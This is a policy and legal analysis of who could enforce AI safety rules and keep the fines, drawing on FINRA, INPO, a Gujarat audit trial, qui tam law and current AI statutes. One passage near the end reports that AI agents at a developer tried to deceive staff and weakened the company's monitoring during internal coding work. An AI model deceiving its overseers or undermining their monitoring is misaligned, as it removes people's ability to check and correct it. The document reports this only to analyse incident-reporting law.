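It is hard to say how much of this came from the NASD's dependence on its members' dues. Market makers sat on its committees, and the NASD wanted companies to list their shares on Nasdaq instead of the New York Stock Exchange. It also treated the firms it regulated as customers, and its managers asked those firms to rate individual examiners. A body funded by the same dues but run by outsiders might have acted sooner.

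The reforms mostly changed who controlled the NASD. It gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board and put regulation and the stock market into separate subsidiaries. Industry committees lost the power to decide whether staff could bring a case. Professional hearing officers began to preside over hearings, although industry representatives kept a majority on each panel. The NASD also agreed to spend $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. Between 2000 and 2006 it sold its stake in Nasdaq, and the proceeds created most of FINRA's current reserves.

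Government supervision had not prevented the failure. An official study had described similar abuses in 1963, and the SEC admitted that it shared responsibility for watching the market. The SEC opened its formal inquiry in late 1994, after press reports, lawsuits and the work of Christie and Schultz, two economists who had found the pattern in price data. Outsiders could not check an AI safety test in the same way if the developer kept the results secret.

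### Nuclear operators and peer pressure

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a self-regulatory body for the US nuclear industry, imposes no fines. Plant operators founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and fund it through dues. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 (best) to 5.

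INPO keeps the ratings confidential but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so an executive whose plant is badly run has to face peers who know its rating. The industry's mutual insurer, which the operators own, requires them to belong to INPO and charges more to insure plants with poor ratings. These premiums resemble those in Hanson's scheme, except that the insurer bases them on inspection results instead of predicted fines.

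Peer pressure works in the nuclear power industry because an accident at one plant threatens every operator. After Three Mile Island, all operators faced public opposition and new regulations, even those that had done nothing wrong. Operators also had little reason to hide good safety methods from each other, since most sold electricity in separate areas.

Even so, the pressure could take years to work. INPO repeatedly criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's leaders a severe criticism of its management, and the top executives soon left. INPO's warnings had more effect once the government had closed the plant.

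American reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns in the 1990s than in the early 1980s. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but how much is uncertain because government rules and equipment also changed.

AI developers partly share this interest, because a disaster involving one company's model could bring strict regulation for all of them. But they compete for the same customers, and a developer that reveals how it tests or protects a model may help a rival. They also have no mutual insurer that could raise a careless member's premiums. A body like INPO would need such an insurer, or a regulator that could block a model's release.

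### Changing who pays the auditor

A randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much stronger evidence about funding than these histories do. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement. The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new system.

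| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees ($480) | 45,000 rupees ($900) |
| Independent checks | None that affected auditors' pay | Engineers remeasured 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

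Under the usual system, the average fee was too low to pay for proper measurements at most factories, and many auditors apparently invented their results. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and other fine particles. Independent engineers measured the same factories and found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would show compliance without attracting attention.

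The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at factories under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The factories also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure that lets researchers combine different pollutants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. Most of it came from less water pollution at the dirtiest factories, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system also raised the estimated reduction. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between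 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Because the trial introduced the changes together, it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another, because a higher fee alone would not stop factories from looking for a lenient auditor, and random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for measurements. Some separate evidence supports the bonus. Auditors in the new system reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the bonus began, although the factories had been getting cleaner.

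The old system already had safeguards like those in proposals to license AI certifiers. The regulator could remove dishonest auditors from its approved list, and no audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. These rules did not prevent widespread false reporting, and the threat of losing a licence does little to deter auditors if nobody checks their work.

In 2015, Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors to factories at random across the state. Factories still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and they cannot choose the auditor. If a government arranged AI inspections the same way, a certifier could report that a client had failed its inspection without losing that client to a more lenient rival.

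AI inspections would be harder to check than pollution measurements in Gujarat, where an engineer could return to the factory about ten days later and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. A second team could repeat an automated test if the developer kept an exact copy of the AI model. But two competent teams might disagree about whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, and a bonus for agreement could encourage the first team to guess what the second would say. There may also be too few qualified inspectors for random assignment to keep them independent of the developers.

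The bonus for auditors in the Gujarat trial depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers' readings. They received no share of any fines, so they did not earn more by finding more violations. The trial is therefore good evidence for paying inspectors independently and checking their work, but it provides little evidence about how they would behave if their wages came from fines.

### Police who raise money

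Studies of American police come closer to that situation. The Justice Department investigated the police in Ferguson, Missouri, and concluded that the city's desire for revenue had strongly influenced how officers issued traffic tickets and fines. *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service* (Goldstein, Sances and You, 2018) examined whether raising money interferes with other police work.

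*Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service* covers 5,935 local governments with their own police forces. Police solved violent and property crimes at lower rates where fees, fines and seized property made up a larger share of local revenue. According to a summary of the paper, a one-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with a 6.1-percentage-point fall in the proportion of violent crimes solved. The effect on violent crime was clearer in small cities, where the same officers are more likely to both write tickets and investigate crimes.

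The estimate cannot hold over a wide range. American police solve fewer than half of violent crimes, so a ten-percentage-point increase in the revenue share would imply that they solved a negative share of them. Cities short of money may also impose more fines and employ fewer detectives. Goldstein and colleagues used several statistical methods to deal with such problems, and the relationship remained. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its exact size.

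Police in many states can also keep money and property that they seize from suspected drug dealers. *Entrepreneurial Police and Drug Enforcement Policy* (Mast, Benson and Rasmussen, 2000) found that laws allowing this raised drug arrests as a share of all arrests by about 20%. This increase is not necessarily excessive, since legislators may have wanted police to pursue drug dealers more vigorously. But if the number of officers stays the same, police have less time for other crimes.

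These studies support the worry that an enforcer will pursue the violations that pay best, such as late safety reports rather than secretly skipped tests. A private AI safety body funded by fines would have an even stronger reason than the police to choose easy cases, because its staff's jobs would depend on the income.

The comparison is weaker in two respects. A driver usually pays a ticket without hiring a lawyer, while a large AI developer could make even a simple case expensive to pursue. A private body could also use its income from easy cases to hire enough investigators for serious ones, though it would still need a reason to take them on.

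Governments may cut an enforcer's regular funding when its income from fines rises, which makes it more dependent on fines. Baicker and Jacobson found in *Finders Keepers* (2007) that local governments reduced police funding when police seized more property, which took back part of the reward. The police then responded to what they could keep after these cuts. A legislature that gave an AI safety body a grant and let it keep fines might similarly cut the grant after a year of high fines. The body would then need fines to pay its ordinary staff. To avoid this, the legislature could set the grant several years in advance and assume, as FINRA does, that there will be no income from fines.

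## Whether a private body may lawfully impose or keep fines

American law lets a private party profit from accusing someone, but it restricts who may judge the case and who may sue over a public wrong, and it sets how closely officials must supervise a private enforcer. Several of these limits bind only the federal government, so a state can try some designs that Congress cannot.

### Judges who profit from convictions

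During Prohibition, the mayor of North College Hill, Ohio, tried people accused of possessing alcohol and collected his court costs only from those he convicted. He fined a man named Tumey $100 and received $12 in costs. Such cases earned him about $100 a month on top of his salary. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that trial by a judge with a direct financial interest in convicting violates due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

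The mayor of Monroeville, another Ohio village, kept none of the money, but his court supplied more than a third of the village's revenue. In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that he could not act as judge either, because he was responsible for the village's finances. The accused could have had a new trial in another court, but the justices held that he was entitled to a neutral judge from the start.

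*Ward* is the more serious obstacle for a fine-financed enforcer. Even if the enforcer paid its hearing officers fixed salaries, they would know that it needed convictions to keep operating. Schmit and Wagner's licensing scheme has this defect, because one body apparently decides who is guilty and collects the fines. A right of appeal to a public agency might not cure it.

Due process restrains only "state actors", meaning governments and private parties whose conduct the law treats as the government's own. In FINRA's *OHO Order 26-13* (2026), a hearing officer explained that anyone who brings a due process claim against FINRA must first show that FINRA is a state actor. Courts have generally treated FINRA as private, even though brokers must join it. But FINRA does not need fines to balance its budget, so these rulings are a weak guide to how courts would treat a body that did.

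### Accusers who profit from convictions

The Supreme Court lets accusers have more of a financial interest in a case than judges. In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), a Labor Department official demanded $103,000 from a restaurant company for violating child labour rules. The penalties the department collected helped reimburse the office that pursued such violations. The Court found no violation of due process, because the official only accused the company. A separate judge heard the company's side and reduced the penalty to $18,500.

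A judge with a stake in a fine can impose it at once, but an accuser must persuade someone else before anyone has to pay. Requiring every accuser to be neutral would also abolish ordinary lawsuits, in which victims seek money for themselves. This reasoning is less convincing when a case settles, because a company may pay before a judge has examined the evidence.

In *Jerrico*, penalties made up less than 1% of the office's budget, and no official's salary depended on them. The Court declined to say how large an accuser's interest could become before it violated due process. A body that earned all its income from penalties would raise that question, though relators and other private plaintiffs already have large personal stakes in their cases.

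Criminal cases are different because prosecutors make many decisions that no judge reviews, such as whom to investigate and what to charge. In *Young v. United States ex rel. Vuitton* (1987), a judge had appointed the fashion company Vuitton's lawyers to prosecute people accused of defying a court order against selling counterfeit Vuitton goods. The Supreme Court reversed the convictions because the prosecutors' client stood to benefit. The ruling rests on the Court's authority over federal courts, so it does not bind the states, but it is a strong reason for a private AI enforcer to seek only civil penalties.

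California applies a similar rule to some civil cases. In 1985 its Supreme Court disqualified a lawyer whom a city had hired to close an adult bookshop at an hourly rate that would double if the city won. In 2010 it let local governments hire lawyers for a share of the proceeds in a suit against lead paint makers, as long as government lawyers controlled the case. A state could therefore pay a private firm from AI penalties, but officials would have to make the important decisions, including whether to settle.

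### Relators and the President's powers

A private enforcer of federal law may also intrude on the President's powers. The Constitution gives the President the executive power (the Vesting Clause), requires the President to see that the laws are faithfully carried out (the Take Care Clause), and specifies how "Officers of the United States" must be appointed (the Appointments Clause). Relators, the private parties who sue on the government's behalf, take on that role by filing a suit, without being appointed.

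In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, brought a qui tam suit accusing her employer of giving Medicare false diagnosis codes. A federal judge in Florida dismissed the suit in 2024, ruling that a relator is an officer of the United States and that nobody had properly appointed Zafirov. The ruling was the first federal decision to hold the False Claims Act's qui tam provisions unconstitutional. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, reversed the ruling on September 1, 2026.

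An officer must exercise significant authority and hold a continuing position established by law. The opinion in *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (law.co, 2026) decides only that relators do not hold such a position. It compares them to a surgeon who examined pension applicants for a fee. The Supreme Court ruled in 1879 that the surgeon was not an officer. The surgeon might conduct fifty examinations in a year or none, and a relator's work is just as irregular. A relator's role ends with the case, even if it lasts for years, and a relator who loses earns nothing.

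The defendants cited the independent counsel, a special prosecutor whom the Supreme Court treated as an officer in 1988 even though the job was limited to a single investigation. The Eleventh Circuit replied that an independent counsel was on the public payroll and that a replacement would continue the work if one left, whereas no new relator can take over from one who gives up.

The ruling leaves open whether qui tam suits violate the Take Care and Vesting Clauses. The district judge must now decide that question, and the answer depends largely on how much control the government keeps. The law firm Akerman (2026) points out that the government defended the suits but conceded in its brief that there would be "substantial questions" if Congress had only recently begun to use qui tam suits. A new AI law could rely on the same long history, but its constitutional case would be strongest if it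 also copied the government's controls under the False Claims Act.

Other courts may rule first. Janssen's appeal against the $1.6 billion judgment raises all three clauses. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026), the Third Circuit heard the appeal in March 2026 and then sent it to mediation. A settlement could therefore end the case without a ruling. The Fifth Circuit upheld qui tam suits in 2001, but two of its judges suggested in 2025 that they might be unconstitutional. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* describes a pending appeal in which a Texas medical practice asks the Fifth Circuit to reconsider.

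Three Supreme Court justices expressed similar doubts in 2023, but the Court declined to hear a case on the question in May 2026. Five appeals courts have upheld the False Claims Act's qui tam provisions and no appeals court has struck them down, according to King & Spalding's *Eleventh Circuit Holds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Do Not Violate the Appointments* (2026). Qui tam suits are therefore lawful for now, but an AI enforcer that relied on them could lose its business if the Supreme Court ruled against them.

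A ruling against relators might also lead to stricter government control of their suits instead of ending them. Akerman reports that the government has asked courts, if they find a violation, to strike only the parts of the Act that limit the government's control. The Fifth Circuit has already read those limits narrowly. Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, upheld the dismissal of a suit over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. The government had first left the suit to the relator and later asked the court to end it. Such control helps defend qui tam suits against the Take Care argument.

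### Whether a permanent enforcer would pass the same test

A permanent AI enforcement body would lack most of the features that saved relators in the *Zafirov* case.

| What the court considered | Relator | Independent counsel | Director of a permanent enforcement body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the role | One case | One investigation | Indefinite |
| Pay | A share of the money if the case succeeds | Public payroll | A salary funded by fines |
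| What happens when the person leaves | No other relator can take over the case | A replacement continues | A replacement continues |
| General duties | None | None beyond the investigation | Continuous monitoring of developers |

Congress would not appropriate the body's money, which is a slight reason not to treat its director as a federal officer. But the director would have a regular salary, and the duties would continue under a successor. If the body also exercised significant authority, such as the power to impose fines, the director would probably be an officer whom the President, a court or the head of a department must appoint. A director whom the President appointed and could dismiss would be less free to act against a developer the administration favoured.

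A non-profit that filed many separate qui tam suits would be in a better position. The Eleventh Circuit noted that a relator may bring several cases in a year, but it still considered the role temporary because it ends with each case. The National Health Care Analysis Group, which filed eleven suits, would probably have passed this test, but it might fail if Congress gave it the exclusive right to sue.

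The Appointments Clause applies only to government officers, so a truly private body could avoid it. But that body would then have to show that Congress may give government power to a private organization.

### Suing without an injury

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury and not just the prospect of a bounty. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court compared a plaintiff whose only interest was the reward to someone who had bet on the result. It still let relators, the private parties who sue on the government's behalf, bring cases because the fraud had injured the government and the False Claims Act transferred part of the government's claim to them.

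Plaintiffs who sue in their own names must have been injured themselves. The credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers, and 8,185 of them sued together. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could recover damages for the false label. Congress had given the other 6,332 a right to sue, but the Court held that they could not recover damages for the label because nobody outside the company had seen it.

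A federal law that let anyone sue an AI developer for skipping a safety test would have the same problem, since the plaintiff would usually have suffered no injury. Congress could instead let the plaintiff sue in the government's name for a share of the penalty. *Stevens* does not fully settle whether that would work, because the government loses no money when a company skips a safety test.

*Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010) suggests that a private body might lawfully keep part of a fine. A patent lawyer sued the clothing company for selling bow ties marked with patents that had expired in the 1950s. The law allowed a penalty of up to $500 per item and gave half to whoever sued. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court that hears patent cases, held that breaking the law was itself an injury to the United States, so the lawyer had standing to sue. Private enforcers filed hundreds of similar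 suits around that time, many over trivial mistakes, and Congress abolished the bounty in 2011.

State courts set their own standing rules. Proposition 65 enforcers can sue in California courts without showing injury, but in 2022 a Texas judge dismissed one of the few suits under SB 8, the state's abortion bounty law, because the plaintiff had suffered no harm. A state considering bounties for AI violations would first need to check whether its own constitution lets uninjured plaintiffs sue.

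### Power that Congress gives to private bodies

The closest American precedent for a chartered AI enforcer is the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit that Congress recognized in 2020 to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission supervises it. The Authority can demand records, have investigators search stables, impose fines and ask courts for orders against violators. By June 2026 its website listed more than 3,300 rulings.

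Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may use federal power only if it is subordinate to a government agency. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit held that the Authority's rule-writing failed this test because the Commission could not reject the Authority's policy choices. Congress then let the Commission change any of the Authority's rules, and the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld the rule-writing on that basis.

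The courts disagree about enforcement. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Duncan (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit that the Authority's enforcement powers are still unconstitutional. The Commission can review a fine, but only after private investigators have searched the premises and a private body has charged and punished the accused. The penalty takes effect immediately unless an official suspends it. The Commission may never examine a case that settles, and it has no role in the Authority's lawsuits.

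Duncan compares the arrangement to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines afterwards. Most people would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the speed limit. In one case, investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance in a vet's trailer. The Authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months, although it accepted that he had bought the substance before the ban and forgotten about it. The Commission declined to review the decision.

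The Sixth Circuit reached the opposite result, most recently in December 2025. It reasoned that the Authority "lacks the final say" because the Commission could write rules to control every stage of enforcement (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional*, 2025). The Fifth Circuit replied that an agency cannot use rules to take back powers that Congress gave to someone else. Congress could avoid this dispute in a new AI law by writing the agency's control into the statute.

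The Eighth Circuit agreed with the Sixth in 2024, but the Supreme Court told it to reconsider. The Fifth Circuit suspended its own ruling, and the Authority still operates, though not in every state, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026). By August 2026 the Supreme Court had received requests to review the Fifth and Sixth Circuits' decisions.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court clearly allowed a private company to calculate the figures that a federal agency used to set charges on telephone companies. Its reasons were that the company made no policy and that the figures had no effect until the agency had a chance to revise them. An AI enforcer could similarly collect evidence and recommend a penalty, leaving an agency to impose it. New York City's idling programme divides the work this way.

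FINRA has more power than that, but the SEC has strong control over it. Duncan notes that the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, take away FINRA's power to enforce them, and remove its directors for cause. The opinion leaves open whether even this much control is enough.

Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* describes a challenge to FINRA by the brokerage firm Alpine Securities. Alpine argued that if FINRA is private, Congress has given it too much power with too little supervision, and that if it is part of the government, nobody has properly appointed its hearing officers.

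In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington gave Alpine a limited victory by barring FINRA from expelling it before the SEC had reviewed the decision. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the judges treated expulsion differently from other penalties because the firm would have to close at once, and a later SEC ruling could not undo the damage. A private body's power to shut down an AI developer's main business would raise the same objection. A fine does less lasting harm because the body can return the money.

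Alpine lost most of the rest of its case on April 23, 2026. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that Judge Beryl Howell held that FINRA is private and subordinate to the SEC. She also rejected the argument that FINRA violates due process by both bringing and judging cases. According to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026), she ruled that Alpine must raise its jury-trial claim directly in an appeals court. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* says the firm will appeal. Another challenge, over whether FINRA's hearing officers need a constitutional appointment, was before the Washington appeals court in July 2026, according to WLF's *Kielczewski v. SEC* (2026). WLF is an advocacy group that supports the challenger.

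States have their own rules on delegating power to private bodies, and under some of them courts consider the body's financial interests. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a law that let a private foundation of cotton growers charge other growers for pest control. One factor in the court's test is whether the private body has a financial interest that conflicts with its public function. That factor would count against a body that depended on fines for its income.

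### Fines that members agree to pay

A contract avoids most of these constitutional problems, because the person who pays has agreed to the enforcer's power. In Britain, a company called ParkingEye managed a shopping centre car park where drivers could park free for two hours, and signs warned that anyone who stayed longer would owe £85. ParkingEye paid the landowner £1,000 a week for the right to run the scheme and earned its income from drivers who broke the rules.

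In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court allowed a private parking company to enforce a charge against Barry Beavis, who had overstayed by 56 minutes and refused to pay. English courts will not enforce a penalty out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects, even if the parties agreed to it. The charge passed this test because ParkingEye had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free for other shoppers, and also in covering its costs and making a profit. English law can therefore accept an enforcer financed by fines, at least when the fine is modest and the rule is clear.

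American courts are stricter. They generally enforce an agreed sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss from breaking the contract, and reject one meant mainly to deter. This rule conflicts with setting fines high enough to deter, which in the earlier example of the skipped safety test meant $16 million for $4 million of harm. An English court might accept $16 million if the body proved that it caught only one violator in four, but an American court might reject even $4 million, because most of the harm would fall on the public rather than on the body owed the money.

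An association of AI developers could argue that a member's violation damages the whole industry's reputation, or send disputes to arbitrators, whose decisions American courts rarely overturn. It would still lose its power over members who left. In 1967 the US Supreme Court let unions fine members who crossed a picket line and sue them for the money. In 1972 it ruled that a union could not fine workers who had resigned from the union before they crossed.

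Statutory fines can be much larger than the loss the violation caused. The Constitution forbids "excessive fines", but courts usually defer to the amount the legislature chose. In a 2021 qui tam case, the Eleventh Circuit upheld a $1.18 million judgment against a clinic whose 214 false claims had cost Medicare $755.54. The law set a minimum penalty for each claim.

### Which obstacle each design faces

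| Design | Main legal obstacle | Change that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A body that judges cases and lives on the fines | Due process, if courts treat it as a state actor | Give the judging to a court |
| Private criminal prosecutors who keep the fines | The *Vuitton* rule in federal courts | Seek civil penalties only |
| Federal qui tam suits over AI safety | Unresolved Take Care and Vesting Clause claims | Let officials take over or dismiss cases |
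| A federal law letting anyone sue in their own name | Standing | Let them sue in the government's name |
| A chartered private body enforcing federal rules | Private nondelegation, or the Appointments Clause if it is governmental | Require an agency to approve charges, penalties and settlements |
| A state bounty law | The state's own standing and delegation rules | Choose a state that allows uninjured plaintiffs |
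| An association that fines its members | The contract rule against penalties, and resignation | Keep fines close to a provable loss and make membership valuable |

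## Who may enforce AI safety rules now, and who receives the penalties

By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed laws on the safety of the most capable AI models. Only public authorities can collect penalties under these laws, and none of the laws gives a share to whoever finds a violation. Private parties can complain to officials or sue under older laws, and some could earn a reward from fines for related offences.

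### The statutes and their penalties

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Two similar laws, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), take effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

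| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Who may seek it | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | The state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General | The state |
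| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident, plus an annual outside audit from 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General | The state |
| EU AI Act | Document the model and summarize its training data; for the most powerful models, also assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | The EU budget |

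Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois penalties, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the reporting deadlines. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* confirms that the Illinois act gives private parties no right to sue.

SB 53 requires all frontier developers to publish a report on each new model and disclose critical incidents. But its penalty section, as Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) reproduces it, applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue that trained a frontier model on investors' money could ignore these duties without owing this penalty.

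SB 53 also limits what an outsider can find out. Developers must publish their frameworks and model reports, but they may remove trade secrets and security details. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California's public records law does not cover incident reports, employees' reports or developers' summaries of the risks of using their models internally. Anyone may report a critical incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

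In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had tried to deceive staff and taken steps to weaken the company's monitoring while doing internal coding work (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Under SB 53, a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's monitoring is a critical incident if it happens outside a test and demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A watchdog might argue that this event qualified and that OpenAI had 15 days to report it, but because such reports are secret, the watchdog could not look up whether OpenAI had done so.

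The Illinois audits should give outsiders better evidence. SB 315 sets rules for publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). If an auditor found that a developer was ignoring its own framework, the audit would supply most of the evidence for a case, although only the Attorney General could bring it.

The EU AI Act gives individuals no right to sue. A company that builds products on someone else's general-purpose model can complain to the Commission's AI Office, and insiders can use a confidential reporting channel, but neither receives a share of any fine. Approved consumer organizations have slightly more power, because the Act is on the list of EU laws they can sue to enforce on behalf of consumers as a group. They can seek an injunction or compensation, and any compensation goes to the consumers.

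The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's annual turnover. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act. It had five original cosponsors, including at least one Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

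The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of outside check. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months and send its findings to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress them.

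The bill's penalties could be much larger than SB 53's because each day of a violation would count separately. A developer that ignored its framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and anyone who defied the suspension could owe up to $10 million a day.

Only the US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had joined the programme, could sue for the ordinary penalties. The bill does not specify who would receive the money. Federal officials must generally deposit what they collect in the Treasury, but it is unclear whether a state could keep the penalties it won.

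Private verifiers could refer violations to the attorneys general, and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. They would receive no share of any fine, but they would have a reason to report serious problems even if the client disliked it, because they could lose their licences. If a model they had approved turned out to be too dangerous, the department would have to revoke the verifier's licence, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Victims could do little to punish a careless verifier, because the bill would protect it from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except when its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

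The bill would also cover more incidents than California's SB 53, which counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The bill has no such condition, so a developer would probably have to report an event like the hack of Hugging Face within 72 hours.

In return, the bill would stop states from enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on developers over safety disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. That would make the core of the California, New York and Illinois statutes unenforceable. A state that wanted to pay bounties for breaches of safety frameworks would then have no enforceable framework law of its own to base them on. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against deceiving customers.

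The FRONTIER Act has made little visible progress. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that on August 24 one of its cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was still pressing for a committee to consider it in September and to add rules on containing AI systems. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Lau and colleagues still described the FRONTIER Act as a proposal at the start of November.

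Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress. A new version of Obernolte's bill would therefore need the support of Democratic leaders, who did not control the House when he introduced the original.

Other proposals also leave penalties to the government. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October 2026 that would require registered outside evaluators to assess frontier models. The Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model only if the model created a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. Critics objected that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would override SB 53. Anthropic said it would revise the part on state laws.

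Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would give private verifiers even less authority. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would have the government alone decide whether a safety framework is adequate and impose every binding consequence. Government staff would also do all inspections until there were enough qualified private verifiers. In the final phase, each developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign a second. A developer could still look for a lenient verifier, but the assigned one might contradict its findings. The Gujarat trial gives some reason to expect this to work, since auditors there reported more honestly when factories could not choose them.

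### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI division signed an accord on AI safety. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the accord's commitments as internal controls, a dedicated oversight team, independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The companies have until December 31 to form their teams and hire auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later.

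These commitments are voluntary, so a company that doesn't hire an auditor by the deadline will not owe a fine under the accord. A private enforcer would have no penalty to collect and no right to demand the audit.

A company could still get into legal trouble over how it describes its compliance. If it advertised independent audits that never took place, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive. If it promised in its published safety framework to use an auditor and then didn't, California could seek a penalty under SB 53. A cautious company might therefore keep the accord's commitments out of its framework, which would make them harder to enforce.

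The administration can also put informal pressure on a signatory. ARI reports that the administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models under unspecified criteria. A developer that wants permission for its next model has a good reason to hire an auditor on time. But outsiders cannot make the administration apply this pressure, and it could spare a company it favoured.

### Complaints to public officials

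The cheapest option for a private enforcer is to file a complaint with an attorney general, as the Midas Project did over GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to act on a complaint or explain a decision to ignore one. The complainant receives nothing if the state wins, so donors must fund the work.

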